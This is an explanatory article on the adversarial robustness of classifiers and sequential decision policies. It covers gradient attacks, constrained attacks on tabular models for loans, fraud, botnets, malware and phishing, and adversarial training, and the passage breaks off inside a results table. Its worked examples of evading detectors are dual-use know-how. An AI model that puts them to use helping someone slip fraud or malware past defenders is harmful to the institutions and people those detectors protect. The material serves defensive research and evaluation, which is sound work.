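# Adversarial robustness of sequential decision policies under plausible, constrained input perturbations

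## Policies, classifiers and perturbed inputs

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research on it concerns models that make one prediction at a time. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first demonstrations of altered inputs defeating spam filters to 2004. They credit two groups with independently finding, in 2013, that an automated search can produce inputs that make neural networks give wrong outputs.

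Many systems make decisions in sequence, such as a game-playing program that checks the board before each move or an adaptive questionnaire that uses the last answer to pick the next question. A policy is the rule that maps what the system has observed so far to its next action or question.

### One prediction or many decisions

A classifier is a function that takes an input, usually a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses or answers on a form, and returns one label from a fixed set. Developers train it on labeled examples, adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the right label. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the label the classifier returns for one input does not affect the next input.

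A health questionnaire can ask up to eight questions from a bank of fifty, one at a time, and then predict whether the patient's risk of dying within four years is high or low. *Learning to Ask Medical Questions using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes transcripts of one such system. Several of them start with smoking, general health and kidney trouble, then move to home ownership for one patient, private insurance for another and social activities for a third. The system also makes mistakes on unperturbed answers. After six answers from a 55-year-old, it put the probability of the high-risk label at 0.282 and predicted low risk, but the true label was high.

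The usual mathematical description of such a system is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- The **state** is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, who goes on to attack a system of this kind, writes the state as the answers so far plus a mask, a row of zeros and ones marking which questions the patient has already had.
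- An **action** is a choice open to the policy. Here it either asks one of the remaining questions or stops and predicts.
- The **transition** function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. Asking about chest pain leads to a state with that answer filled in.
- The **reward** is a number received after each action. Suppose each question costs 0.02, a correct prediction earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing.
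- The **discount** γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards over the whole episode:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

With γ = 1, a correct prediction after six questions gives a return of 0.88 and a wrong one gives −0.12. With γ = 0.9, the final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.53 after six questions, so the discount also favours short questionnaires. The policy is trained to raise the return, and an attacker tries to lower it. The return can fall even when accuracy does not. If an attacker causes the policy to ask all eight questions before it predicts correctly, the return with γ = 1 is 0.84.

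Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from s if the first action is a and the policy chooses the rest. The value of each state depends on the value of the next through the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state. A bad early action therefore lowers the expected return from that point onwards.

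A policy often cannot observe the state directly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses the partially observable version of the process, which adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. This version fits the questionnaire better, because the patient's health is the state and the recorded answers are only observations of it. A patient who smokes but answers "no" changes the observation, not the state.

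### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. Schott and colleagues define it as the closest input x′ to the original x for which the model's output changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turn the problem round: they fix a set S of allowed changes δ in advance and look for the one that does most damage,

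$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where L is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. Most published results take this second form, and the size of S is the perturbation budget, ε.

A perturbation budget depends on how distance is measured. The L-infinity distance between two inputs is the largest change to any single number, and the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. Suppose an input has eight answers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 lets all eight move by 0.1 at once, a change with an L2 length of 0.1 × √8, or about 0.28. An L2 budget of that size allows the same change, but it also allows one answer to move by 0.28 if the other seven stay fixed. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) matches its budgets this way. It also uses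 the L1 distance, the sum of the sizes of the changes, under which the same ε of 0.1 would let one answer move by 0.8. In the video game Pong, its L1 attack used the budget to draw a fake ball below the real one.

An L1 limit is more realistic for a questionnaire, because people who lie on forms lie about a few things and tell the truth about the rest. Any distance limit is still crude, because it can allow impossible inputs, such as a value of 0.1 for a yes/no answer stored as 0 or 1. The constraint set, which is the set of rules an input must satisfy to be possible in its domain, determines whether a patient could have filled in an altered form.

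### Finding the damaging change

The simplest method uses the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each input number, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only its sign and moving every number by the full budget in the direction that hurts:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

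A model with two features can illustrate the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let x₁ be a patient's difficulty with stairs and x₂ how often the patient exercises, both from 0 to 1. The model computes a score z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2 and predicts high risk when z is above zero. It converts the score to a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A patient with x = (0.5, 0.3), whose correct label is high risk, scores 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.57. The gradient of the logistic loss at this point is about (−0.85, 1.28). Its sign is (−1, +1), so the attack understates the trouble with stairs and overstates the exercise. With ε = 0.1 the altered input is (0.4, 0.4) and the score becomes 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.2 = −0.2, so the probability falls to 0.45 and the prediction changes to low risk. The other three ways to move both answers by exactly 0.1 leave the prediction at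 high risk.

The score fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 3). This sum grows with the number of inputs, which is why high-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable. With fifty answers and the same average weight, the score would drop by 12.5, although no single answer would move further. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under the gradient-sign attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. For a logistic model, the gradient-sign step is exactly the worst change the budget allows.

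For a neural network it is only an approximation, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps. After each one it recomputes the gradient and, if the input has left the budget, projects it back to the nearest allowed point. In the L-infinity case, this means clipping each number to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, and they acknowledge that it does not rule out rare points with higher loss that gradients fail to find.

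Why the single step works so well on networks is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed its success to networks being too linear, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found the networks more non-linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The attack still works, but the two-feature example illustrates the method and should not be taken to explain what happens inside a network.

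Nobody has labelled the correct action in each frame of a game, so Huang and colleagues applied the step to a policy by treating its preferred action as correct and pushing the input away from that action. They tested policies for four Atari games, trained with three algorithms. With full access to the network and an L-infinity budget of 0.001 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack in many cases cut the average score by half or more.

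A change that small disappears when the frame is saved again as an ordinary 8-bit image, whose steps are about 0.004. The result is therefore striking as a measure of fragility but weaker as a description of a threat, because the attacker has to alter the values after conversion. The method also treats each frame as a separate classification problem. Radanović, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, object that this ignores the sequential nature of the task, because making the agent act differently is a poor proxy for lowering its total reward.

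### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and works by sending inputs and watching outputs, or by attacking a substitute model and hoping that the same altered input also fools the target. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one policy also lowered the scores of others trained for the same game. The loss was smaller when the training algorithm differed too, but it was still significant for most games.

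An applicant who adjusts their answers on the health questionnaire to get cheaper insurance is a black-box attacker with perhaps one try. The vendor's testers act as white-box attackers to approximate the worst case, so their success rate will normally overstate what the applicant can achieve.

Testing a defence against attacks that don't account for it causes errors in the other direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. Evaluations meant to include such attacks often still fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each defence needs an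 attack fitted to it.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets the wrong outcome it wanted, and robust accuracy is the share of all cases that the model still decides correctly under attack. The two need not add up to 100%. For example, if a model is right on 90 of 100 patients and the attacker attacks only those 90 and flips 45, the attack success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 45%.

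### What the attacker can change

An attacker can interfere with a sequential system at more points than with a classifier. Surveys group these points differently. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies, but four are enough here.

An attack on observations changes the policy's input but not the underlying state, as when a patient gives a false answer. Researchers formalise this case as the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An attack on actions replaces the action the policy chose. For example, the system might select a question about chest pain while the screen shows one about hay fever. An attack on the dynamics changes the transition function itself. For example, someone might reword a question so that equally ill patients answer it differently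 than before. An attacker can also corrupt the training data, including the rewards, before the policy is deployed. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists work on several such poisoning attacks and separates them from attacks that perturb a deep network's observations at decision time.

The discussion below focuses mainly on attacks on observations. Wu and colleagues find that most published attacks on deep reinforcement learning target the state space, a category in which they include observations. For a questionnaire, altering observations is also the only attack that anyone able to answer the questions can carry out.

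In a two-player game, each side's moves are part of what the other side sees, so an opponent can steer a policy into unfamiliar positions by playing legal moves, without tampering with its observations. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this indirect influence as a separate category. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an earlier demonstration, in a zero-sum game, that an opponent trained for the purpose easily beats a well-trained policy. No distance budget applies to such an attack, and every input it produces is possible under the rules of the game.

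### Defences and the problem of sequence

Defences fall into four broad families. Adversarial training shows the model altered inputs with their correct labels during training. Input validation checks each input before the model uses it and rejects or repairs the suspect ones. Certified bounds are mathematical proofs that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. Redundant questioning asks for the same information in more than one way, so that a single false answer carries less weight.

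Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training and certified methods among the most promising mitigations for classifiers, though these methods somewhat reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and formal proofs require heavy computation. Does a defence that works on single predictions still work when each decision determines the system's next input?

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that perturbations compound along a trajectory in a way that has no counterpart in supervised learning, the training of models on labelled examples. In the questionnaire, the eight yes/no questions form a tree with 256 possible runs of answers. A false answer to the last question corrupts one input to the final prediction, but a false answer to the first moves the patient into the other half of the tree, where the policy may never ask the question whose honest answer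 would have exposed the false one. A classifier that gets the complete form at least has that answer as an input.

Asking questions in sequence can also help the defender. A policy with questions left can use one to check an answer that looks odd, which a classifier given a completed form cannot do.

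## Constraints that make a perturbation plausible

A perturbation budget only limits how far an input can move. This is usually enough to keep an image plausible, because a photograph with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph. But in tabular data, each field has its own meaning, and many combinations of values are impossible.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, describe a fraud detector with two inputs, the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. They ask whether a change from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is. Distance is little help in judging the device change because models usually store a field like this in one-hot form, as a row of zeros with a single 1 under the right category. Swapping the phones changes two of those numbers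 by 1. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore forbids this realistic change, but it allows an impossible device that is 0.9 Android and 0.1 iPhone.

A perturbation can also be implausible because it breaks the relationship between values that depend on one another. Suppose a hospital record holds a patient's lowest and highest heart rates for the day, 72 and 75 beats a minute, scaled so that 200 equals 1. An L-infinity budget of 0.02 lets each value move by 4 beats, enough to raise the lowest rate to 76 and reduce the highest to 71.

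### What the rules look like

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) gives constraint sets for data on loans, network traffic, computer programs and web addresses.

Some rules prevent the attacker from changing certain fields at all. In the loan data, the 19 fields that the lender controls are treated as immutable. In the traffic data, which mixes normal activity with that of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), 324 of the 756 fields are immutable. Other rules block change in only one direction. For example, the botnet's operator can't reduce the number of connections.

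A plausible perturbation must also respect each field's data type and range. A count is a whole number, a one-hot field has exactly one 1, and a packet in the traffic data can't exceed 1,500 bytes. For the loans, each field's range runs from the lowest to the highest value in the training data. This is convenient but a little too strict, since it rules out any applicant richer than those in the training data.

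The hardest rules to satisfy relate several fields to each other. A borrower's open accounts can't outnumber their total accounts, and a web address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. The monthly instalment I on a loan depends on the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

The monthly instalment on a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month is 332.14. Suppose an attacker cuts the rate to 0.9% and leaves everything else alone. Even this small change makes the record impossible, because the instalment should now be 326.44. The attacker can repair the record by lowering the instalment to 326.44 or by raising the loan to about 10,175, but this second change may move the model's score away from the attacker's goal.

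If the lender sets the interest rate, the applicant can't start by changing it. They can ask for 9,000 instead of 10,000, but then the instalment has to fall to 298.93.

Relations can also hold between successive inputs, as when an earlier answer limits a later one, but each record in these datasets stands alone.

Cost limits which inputs an attacker is willing to produce, even when those inputs are possible. For example, anyone can buy an old social-media account with a long history, but a spammer will do so only if they expect the account to earn back its price.

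### Turning rules into numbers

An attack algorithm needs the rules in a form it can compute with. Simonetto and colleagues use a small grammar that builds rules from numerical expressions. A rule can join two others with "and" or "or", compare two expressions with a sign such as = or ≤, or require a field f to take a value from a list. An expression is a constant c, a field, the value x_i that field i had before the attack, or the sum, difference, product or quotient of two expressions. Including x_i lets the grammar express immutability, as f = x_i, and one-way limits, such as f ≥ x_i for the botnet's connections. An if-then rule is rewritten with "or", so "if the address contains 'http', it contains at least one slash" becomes "the address contains no 'http', or it contains at least one slash".

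Each rule then becomes a penalty, which is zero when the record satisfies the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty | Example, in raw units |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | 12 open accounts out of 10 in total: 2 |
| a = b | \|a − b\| | instalment of 332.14 where the formula gives 326.44: 5.70 |
| a is on a list | distance to the nearest value on the list | a yes/no answer of 0.1: 0.1 |
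| A and B | sum of the two penalties | zero only if both rules hold |
| A or B | smaller of the two penalties | zero as soon as one rule holds |

The penalties for all the rules add up to a single number, and a record is feasible when that number is zero.

### Attacks that search within the rules

To test their methods, Simonetto and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which borrowers would fail to repay. They then selected 4,000 test loans that borrowers had failed to repay and tried to make the network rate them as safe. Each field ranged from 0 to 1, and the attacker could move a record by an L2 distance of at most 0.2. The largest possible distance between two records is about 6.86.

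Ordinary PGD fooled the network on 22.20% of the loans, but none of the altered records satisfied the rules. A mathematical solver then took each record from PGD and searched for a nearby one that satisfied the rules and stayed within the budget. It found one for 2.43% of the loans, but the network classified all of these repaired records correctly.

Their next method, constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD), builds the rules into the search. It looks for the change δ that maximises

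$$l(h(x+\delta), y) - \sum_{\omega_i \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x+\delta, \omega_i)$$

where l is the loss, h the model, y the correct label and each ω_i one rule in the constraint set Ω. Each step therefore follows a compromise between fooling the model and satisfying the rules. Some penalties are not convex, which makes their gradients a poor guide, so C-PGD leaves them out of the gradient and applies a repair function at each step that resets the affected fields directly.

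C-PGD produced feasible records for 61.68% of the loans and fooled the network on 22.03%, but it did both for only 9.85%. If the two outcomes had been independent, it would have done both for about 13.6%, which suggests that the two aims conflict. It failed completely on the botnet data, where 360 rules add 360 terms to the loss, and the gradients of these terms often point in different or opposite directions.

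MoEvA2, the other attack in the paper, uses no gradients. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate records and improves it over many generations. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its parameters. The search starts from copies of the original record, because the original already satisfies the rules. In each generation, it combines pairs of candidates, makes random changes to the mutable fields and scores every candidate on three things:

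- the probability that the model assigns to the class the attacker wants to escape
- the distance from the original
- the total penalty

It prefers candidates that no other candidate beats on all three, rather than adding the three into one score. A record that breaks a rule slightly but almost fools the model can therefore survive long enough for later changes to repair it. Gradient descent follows a single path and keeps no such pool of candidates.

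| Attack on the loan network | Feasible and within budget | Fooled the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00% | 22.20% | 0.00% |
| PGD, then a solver | 2.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| MoEvA2 | 100.00% | 99.90% | 97.48% |

A bank that stopped testing after C-PGD would have concluded that its network withstood about nine attacks in ten. The network, rules and budget were the same in every row, and only the quality of the search changed.

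The botnet network shows the same effect with a single attack, MoEvA2, which succeeded on 12.92% of the examples after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. Giving C-PGD more steps helped much less. Doubling them from 1,000 to 2,000 raised its success on the loans from 9.85% to 10.75% and left it at zero on the botnet data.

### A stronger gradient attack

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that C-PGD failed because it was poorly tuned, not because gradients are useless under constraints. Their version, CAPGD, makes four changes. It halves its step size when the loss stops improving, whereas C-PGD follows a fixed schedule. It carries some momentum from one step to the next. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, to avoid getting stuck among impossible records. After every step,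 it sets any field that a rule defines by an equation to the value the equation gives. For example, when the loan amount falls to 9,000, the instalment becomes 298.93 before the next step begins.

The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first because it takes little compute, then runs MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed. The evaluation covers five neural-network designs on each of four datasets, with an L2 budget of 0.5. In one dataset, the model predicts whether intensive care patients will survive, and the attack tries to make it predict survival for patients who died. The table gives robust accuracy on the attacked class for some of the models.

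| Data and network | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Intensive care, STG | 77.6% | 77.5% | 65.1% | 68.8% | 63.8% |
| Botnet, RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

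C-PGD looks even weaker here than in 2021, partly because all the constrained gradient attacks ran for only ten steps, though CAPGD still broke several models under the same limit. CAA matched or beat every other attack in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network and was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone.

Robust accuracy can be misleading when the attack is weak. If an attack returns an impossible record, the evaluation counts the model's classification as correct. This is reasonable, since nobody could submit that record, but it means the model can score well because the attack failed to follow the rules. A score of 68.3% both under C-PGD and without any attack means that C-PGD found no valid perturbation that lowered accuracy, but one may still exist.

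Even CAA's results depend on how long the search runs. The RLN network on botnet data kept 94.0% accuracy when MoEvA2 ran for 100 generations, but fell below 40% with 200 and reached zero with 1,000. The STG and TabTransformer networks stayed at about 95% throughout, so some of the apparent robustness may be real, although a failed search can't prove that. None of these models had a defence, such as retraining on feasible adversarial examples.

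### Rules mined from data

All of these attacks need someone to write the rules first. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them automatically by searching the training data for denial constraints, each of which lists statements that can't all be true of the same pair of records. If one record in the pair is a known training example, the constraint becomes a rule about the other, for example that no web address this short contains this many digits. The system keeps constraints with a violation rate of up to 1%, so that one malformed record doesn't eliminate a useful rule.

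The attack then runs in two stages. The first is a version of PGD for tabular data, which scales each step to the range of the field, rounds integer fields to whole numbers, and changes categories only from one valid value to another. It can also freeze the fields that matter least, so that fewer fields change. In the second stage, a solver adjusts the result to satisfy the mined rules, letting as few fields vary as it can and never more than half.

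A solver failed badly on the loan network in 2021. Ben-Tov and colleagues credit CaFA's better results to its first stage, which breaks fewer rules and so leaves the solver less to undo. Against standard neural networks on three datasets (phishing pages, bank marketing and income prediction), CaFA had a higher rate of feasible successes than C-PGD or MoEvA2, and its successful attacks changed 15–30% of the fields on average.

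These rates depend on the quality of the mined rules. On the bank data, the researchers' preferred set of 5,000 rules accepted 88.3% of genuine test records and caught 75.1% of deliberately corrupted records. A set of 3.5 million rules caught every corrupted record but accepted only 14.4% of the genuine ones. An attack that satisfies the preferred set may still produce an impossible record, and some real customers' records would violate the same rules.

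The rules can also exclude records that are rare but possible. To measure quality, the researchers used four hand-written rules as ground truth, one of which requires a student to be single and no older than 35. This holds for 99.8% of the bank's records, but a student can be married and 40. A reviewer might look twice at such a record, so the rule tests plausibility reasonably well but feasibility poorly.

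Ben-Tov and colleagues also revisited a claim that constraints by themselves protect models. Sheatsley and colleagues had concluded this after their attacks on a phishing detector succeeded at most 60.0% of the time under rules mined with a different algorithm. CaFA succeeded 87.6% of the time under rules of the same type. The constraints had limited the earlier attacks, and Sheatsley and colleagues mistook this for robustness in the model.

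### Changing the record or the thing it describes

A feature-space attack directly changes the numbers that a model receives, while a problem-space attack changes the real object they describe, such as a web page or a program, and lets the system compute the numbers from it. Problem-space attacks produce feasible inputs by construction, but each domain needs its own tools for altering objects without breaking them. Feature-space attacks work across domains, but they can produce a combination of values that no real object would have.

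It is often hard to construct a real object that matches a perturbed set of numerical features. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, note that a lender may add its own fields to an application before the model sees it. The applicant may not know that these fields exist or how to keep them consistent, and a monitoring system can quarantine records that break the consistency rules. The paper's ten test scenarios therefore combine five levels of access to the model and its training data with attackers who do or don't know the rules.

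CaFA provides a rare test of whether feature-space attacks can be reproduced in real inputs. The researchers collected 11 real phishing pages that their model had detected, ran the attacks on the pages' features, and tried to edit each page and its address by hand to match. They got up to about 55% of the pages past the detector with inconspicuous changes. Changing fewer fields helped, since editing only the links on a page is easier than editing several parts that depend on each other. Enforcing the mined rules as well did not help further, because the miner had missed subtle relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of link. With 11 pages, each success changes the rate by nine percentage points, so the ranking of similar methods is uncertain.

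A questionnaire closes most of this gap, because the patient's answers are the raw material of the record.

The difference between record and object also affects what counts as an attack. An applicant who really borrows 9,000 instead of 10,000 may be a safer borrower, so a model that changes its prediction may be right. Simonetto and colleagues assume that the correct label stays the same after a small change, which is one reason they keep a distance limit as well as the rules. Kireev and colleagues drop this assumption and treat any feasible input that the attacker can afford and that gets past the model as a threat, even if the true label has changed.

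### What the attacker can afford

Kireev and colleagues limit perturbations by monetary cost instead of distance. Their cost-bounded attacker can make any feasible change from x to x′ whose cost c(x, x′) is within a budget ε. Raising a field can cost a different amount than lowering it, and the costs of several changes add up.

A fixed budget still treats every success as equally valuable, although a fraudster gains more from a $2,000 transaction than from a $200 one. The researchers therefore add a utility-bounded attacker, who goes ahead only if the gain g minus the cost reaches a chosen margin τ:

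$$g(x') - c(x, x') \ge \tau$$

With τ = 0, the attacker accepts any fraud that at least breaks even. If a successful fraud brings in $200 and requires a different type of card for $15 and a new email domain for $5 (invented prices), its utility is $180, so an attacker who demands a margin of $190 would reject it.

To find such attacks, they treat every feasible record as a point on a graph and link records that differ in one field. At each step, the algorithm makes the change that most raises the model's score for the attacker's target class per unit of cost. It needs only the model's scores, and on one of the networks its solutions cost 3% more on average than the cheapest possible ones.

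In a test on about 600,000 financial transactions, the attacker could change the card type, email domain and device. Against an undefended TabNet model, the attack succeeded on nearly every test example the model had classified correctly, with an average profit of $125 per success.

In their experiment on detecting Twitter bots, attacks with a cost budget of 1,000 succeeded on 80.24% of accounts, averaged over three types of model. The rate fell to 21.63% when attacks also had to be profitable, so most of the successes under the fixed budget would have lost the attacker money. A defender who only wants to stop profitable attacks therefore faces a much smaller problem, provided that the cost estimates are right. The estimates come from the defender's own knowledge of the domain, and if they are too high, the defender will miss profitable attacks.

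For simplicity, Kireev and colleagues avoid fields that depend on each other and treat every field the attacker can change as independent, so their attacks never have to satisfy anything like the instalment rule. Simonetto and colleagues include such relations in their constraints but measure the attacker's effort by L2 distance, which puts changes to the loan amount and the borrower's job on the same scale. CaFA also enforces relations between fields, and it measures effort roughly by how many fields change and how far each one moves within its range. It does not assign monetary costs to those changes.

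### Would anyone notice?

A feasible input can be implausible. A request to borrow 10,174.68 can satisfy the instalment formula, but a loan officer may still find the amount odd.

Researchers disagree on how much imperceptibility matters. Kireev and colleagues consider it ill-defined for tabular data and often irrelevant, since a fraudster who raises a transaction from $200 to $2,000 without being caught has succeeded. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy argue that it remains important where people check the model's decisions, as bank staff may do. Both positions are reasonable for different systems, since only the automated checks matter if no person ever looks at the record.

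In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) consider changes to the values in a table easy for people to spot, and they measure how noticeable attacks are as well as how often they succeed. They compare five attacks on four models and eleven datasets, using four measures. Proximity is how close the altered record stays to the original, and sparsity is how few fields change. Deviation and sensitivity concern how well the altered record fits the statistical distribution of the data. They find that some attacks favour success and others favour changes that are hard to notice.

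The LowProFool attack was designed to be inconspicuous. It weights each field by how strongly it correlates with the outcome, on the theory that people watch the important fields most closely, and steers its changes towards the others. Those changes may have been hard to notice, but in Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy's comparison of gradient attacks, they rarely both satisfied the rules and fooled the model. Across all four datasets and five networks, LowProFool succeeded on only 3 original records, against more than 6,500 for CAPGD.

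All of these measures stand in for a human reviewer. In 2024, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy observed that none of the definitions of imperceptibility they reviewed for tabular data had been tested against human judgement or compared with the others. They used L2 distance because it was the most established option. A hospital or bank can therefore use their robust accuracies to see how often a feasible change within that distance fools the model, but the share of those changes that a nurse or loan officer would catch is unknown.

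## Adversarial training of classifiers on feasible inputs

Adversarial training moves the attacker's search into the training process. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss that remains after an attacker has altered each example as damagingly as the limits allow:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i \in S} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

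n is the number of training examples, and each example i gets its own change δᵢ from the set S of allowed changes. PGD, CAPGD and MoEvA2 search for the same inner maximum when they attack a trained model. If the data must satisfy constraints, S should contain only changes that keep the record feasible.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training loop approximates it:

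1. Take a batch of training examples with their correct labels.
2. Attack each one, using the model's current parameters.
3. Keep the original label on the altered example.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples, often mixed with unaltered ones.
5. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

The two-answer risk model, z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2, can illustrate one pass of adversarial training. A high-risk patient at (0.5, 0.3) avoided detection by answering (0.4, 0.4), which scores −0.2. A training step on the altered answers, with the label still "high risk" and a learning rate of 0.5, changes the model to z = 2.11x₁ − 2.89x₂ + 0.47. The altered answers now score 0.16, so the attack fails, and no other change within the same budget gives a lower score.

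The step also introduces an error. The old rule correctly rated a healthy patient who truthfully answers (0.4, 0.4) as low risk, but the new rule rates that patient as high risk. Robust accuracy therefore means little without clean accuracy, the share of unaltered cases that the model decides correctly.

Adversarial retraining and adversarial fine-tuning both take less compute than full adversarial training. Adversarial retraining attacks a trained model once, adds the altered examples to the training data and trains again. It works even for models without gradients, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. But the altered examples target the old model, so they may miss some of the new model's weaknesses. Adversarial fine-tuning trains normally for some epochs (passes through the data) and then only on adversarial examples. Researchers adopted it because full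 adversarial training takes 8 to 10 times as much compute as normal training.

### The price of feasible examples

All three procedures need many adversarial examples, and feasible ones are slow to make. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, measured the average time per example.

| Domain | Simple attack | Realistic attack | Slowdown |
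|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | PWWS, 0.57 s | 3.8× |
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | TextFooler, 0.7 s | 4.7× |
| Botnet traffic | PGD, 0.12 s | FENCE, 0.95 s | 7.9× |
| Malware | PGD, 0.002 s | AIMED, 45.3 s | 22,650× |

AIMED is slow because it edits the malicious Windows program and runs each version in an isolated machine to check that it still works. Attacking 1,500 programs once takes about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD. Ten epochs of full adversarial training with AIMED would take about 190 hours for the attacks alone. Few domains have a publicly available attack of this kind, so researchers usually have to build one.

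Using seven datasets from three domains, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training a model on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, could make it resist realistic attacks.

For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, offensive tweets and news stories, training it for one epoch on clean text and four on adversarial text. The DeepWordBug attack changes characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler replaces words with others of similar meaning, as in "faintly executed comedy". A proofreading program removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's. They tested the models on TextFooler and on PWWS, another synonym attack that none of the models had trained on.

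The botnet traffic experiments used full adversarial training with an L2 budget of 12. The realistic attack was FENCE, which changes a field and then updates the fields that depend on it. Every record it produced therefore satisfied the known rules, while none of the PGD records did.

The malware detector was a random forest, retrained once on altered versions of 1,500 malicious programs. The examples that took little compute to generate came from PGD and from MoEvA2, run with and without its constraints.

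Each cell below gives clean performance and then robust accuracy against the realistic attack, both in per cent. For the botnet data, clean performance is the AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random botnet record above a random legitimate one, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Data and test attack | No defence | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, PWWS | 83.68 / 12.22 | 83.40 / 19.57 | 80.49 / 27.51 |
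| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 81.04 / 18.45 | 77.11 / 28.01 | 78.47 / 44.95 |
| News, PWWS | 89.60 / 32.37 | 89.80 / 39.87 | 89.90 / 45.72 |
| Botnet Neris, FENCE | 97.54 / 0.00 | 97.30 / 100 | 96.61 / 100 |
| Botnet Rbot, FENCE | 63.52 / 84.85 | 63.52 / 100 | 59.64 / 100 |
| Botnet Virut, FENCE | 79.96 / 70.84 | 78.75 / 100 | 71.91 / 100 |
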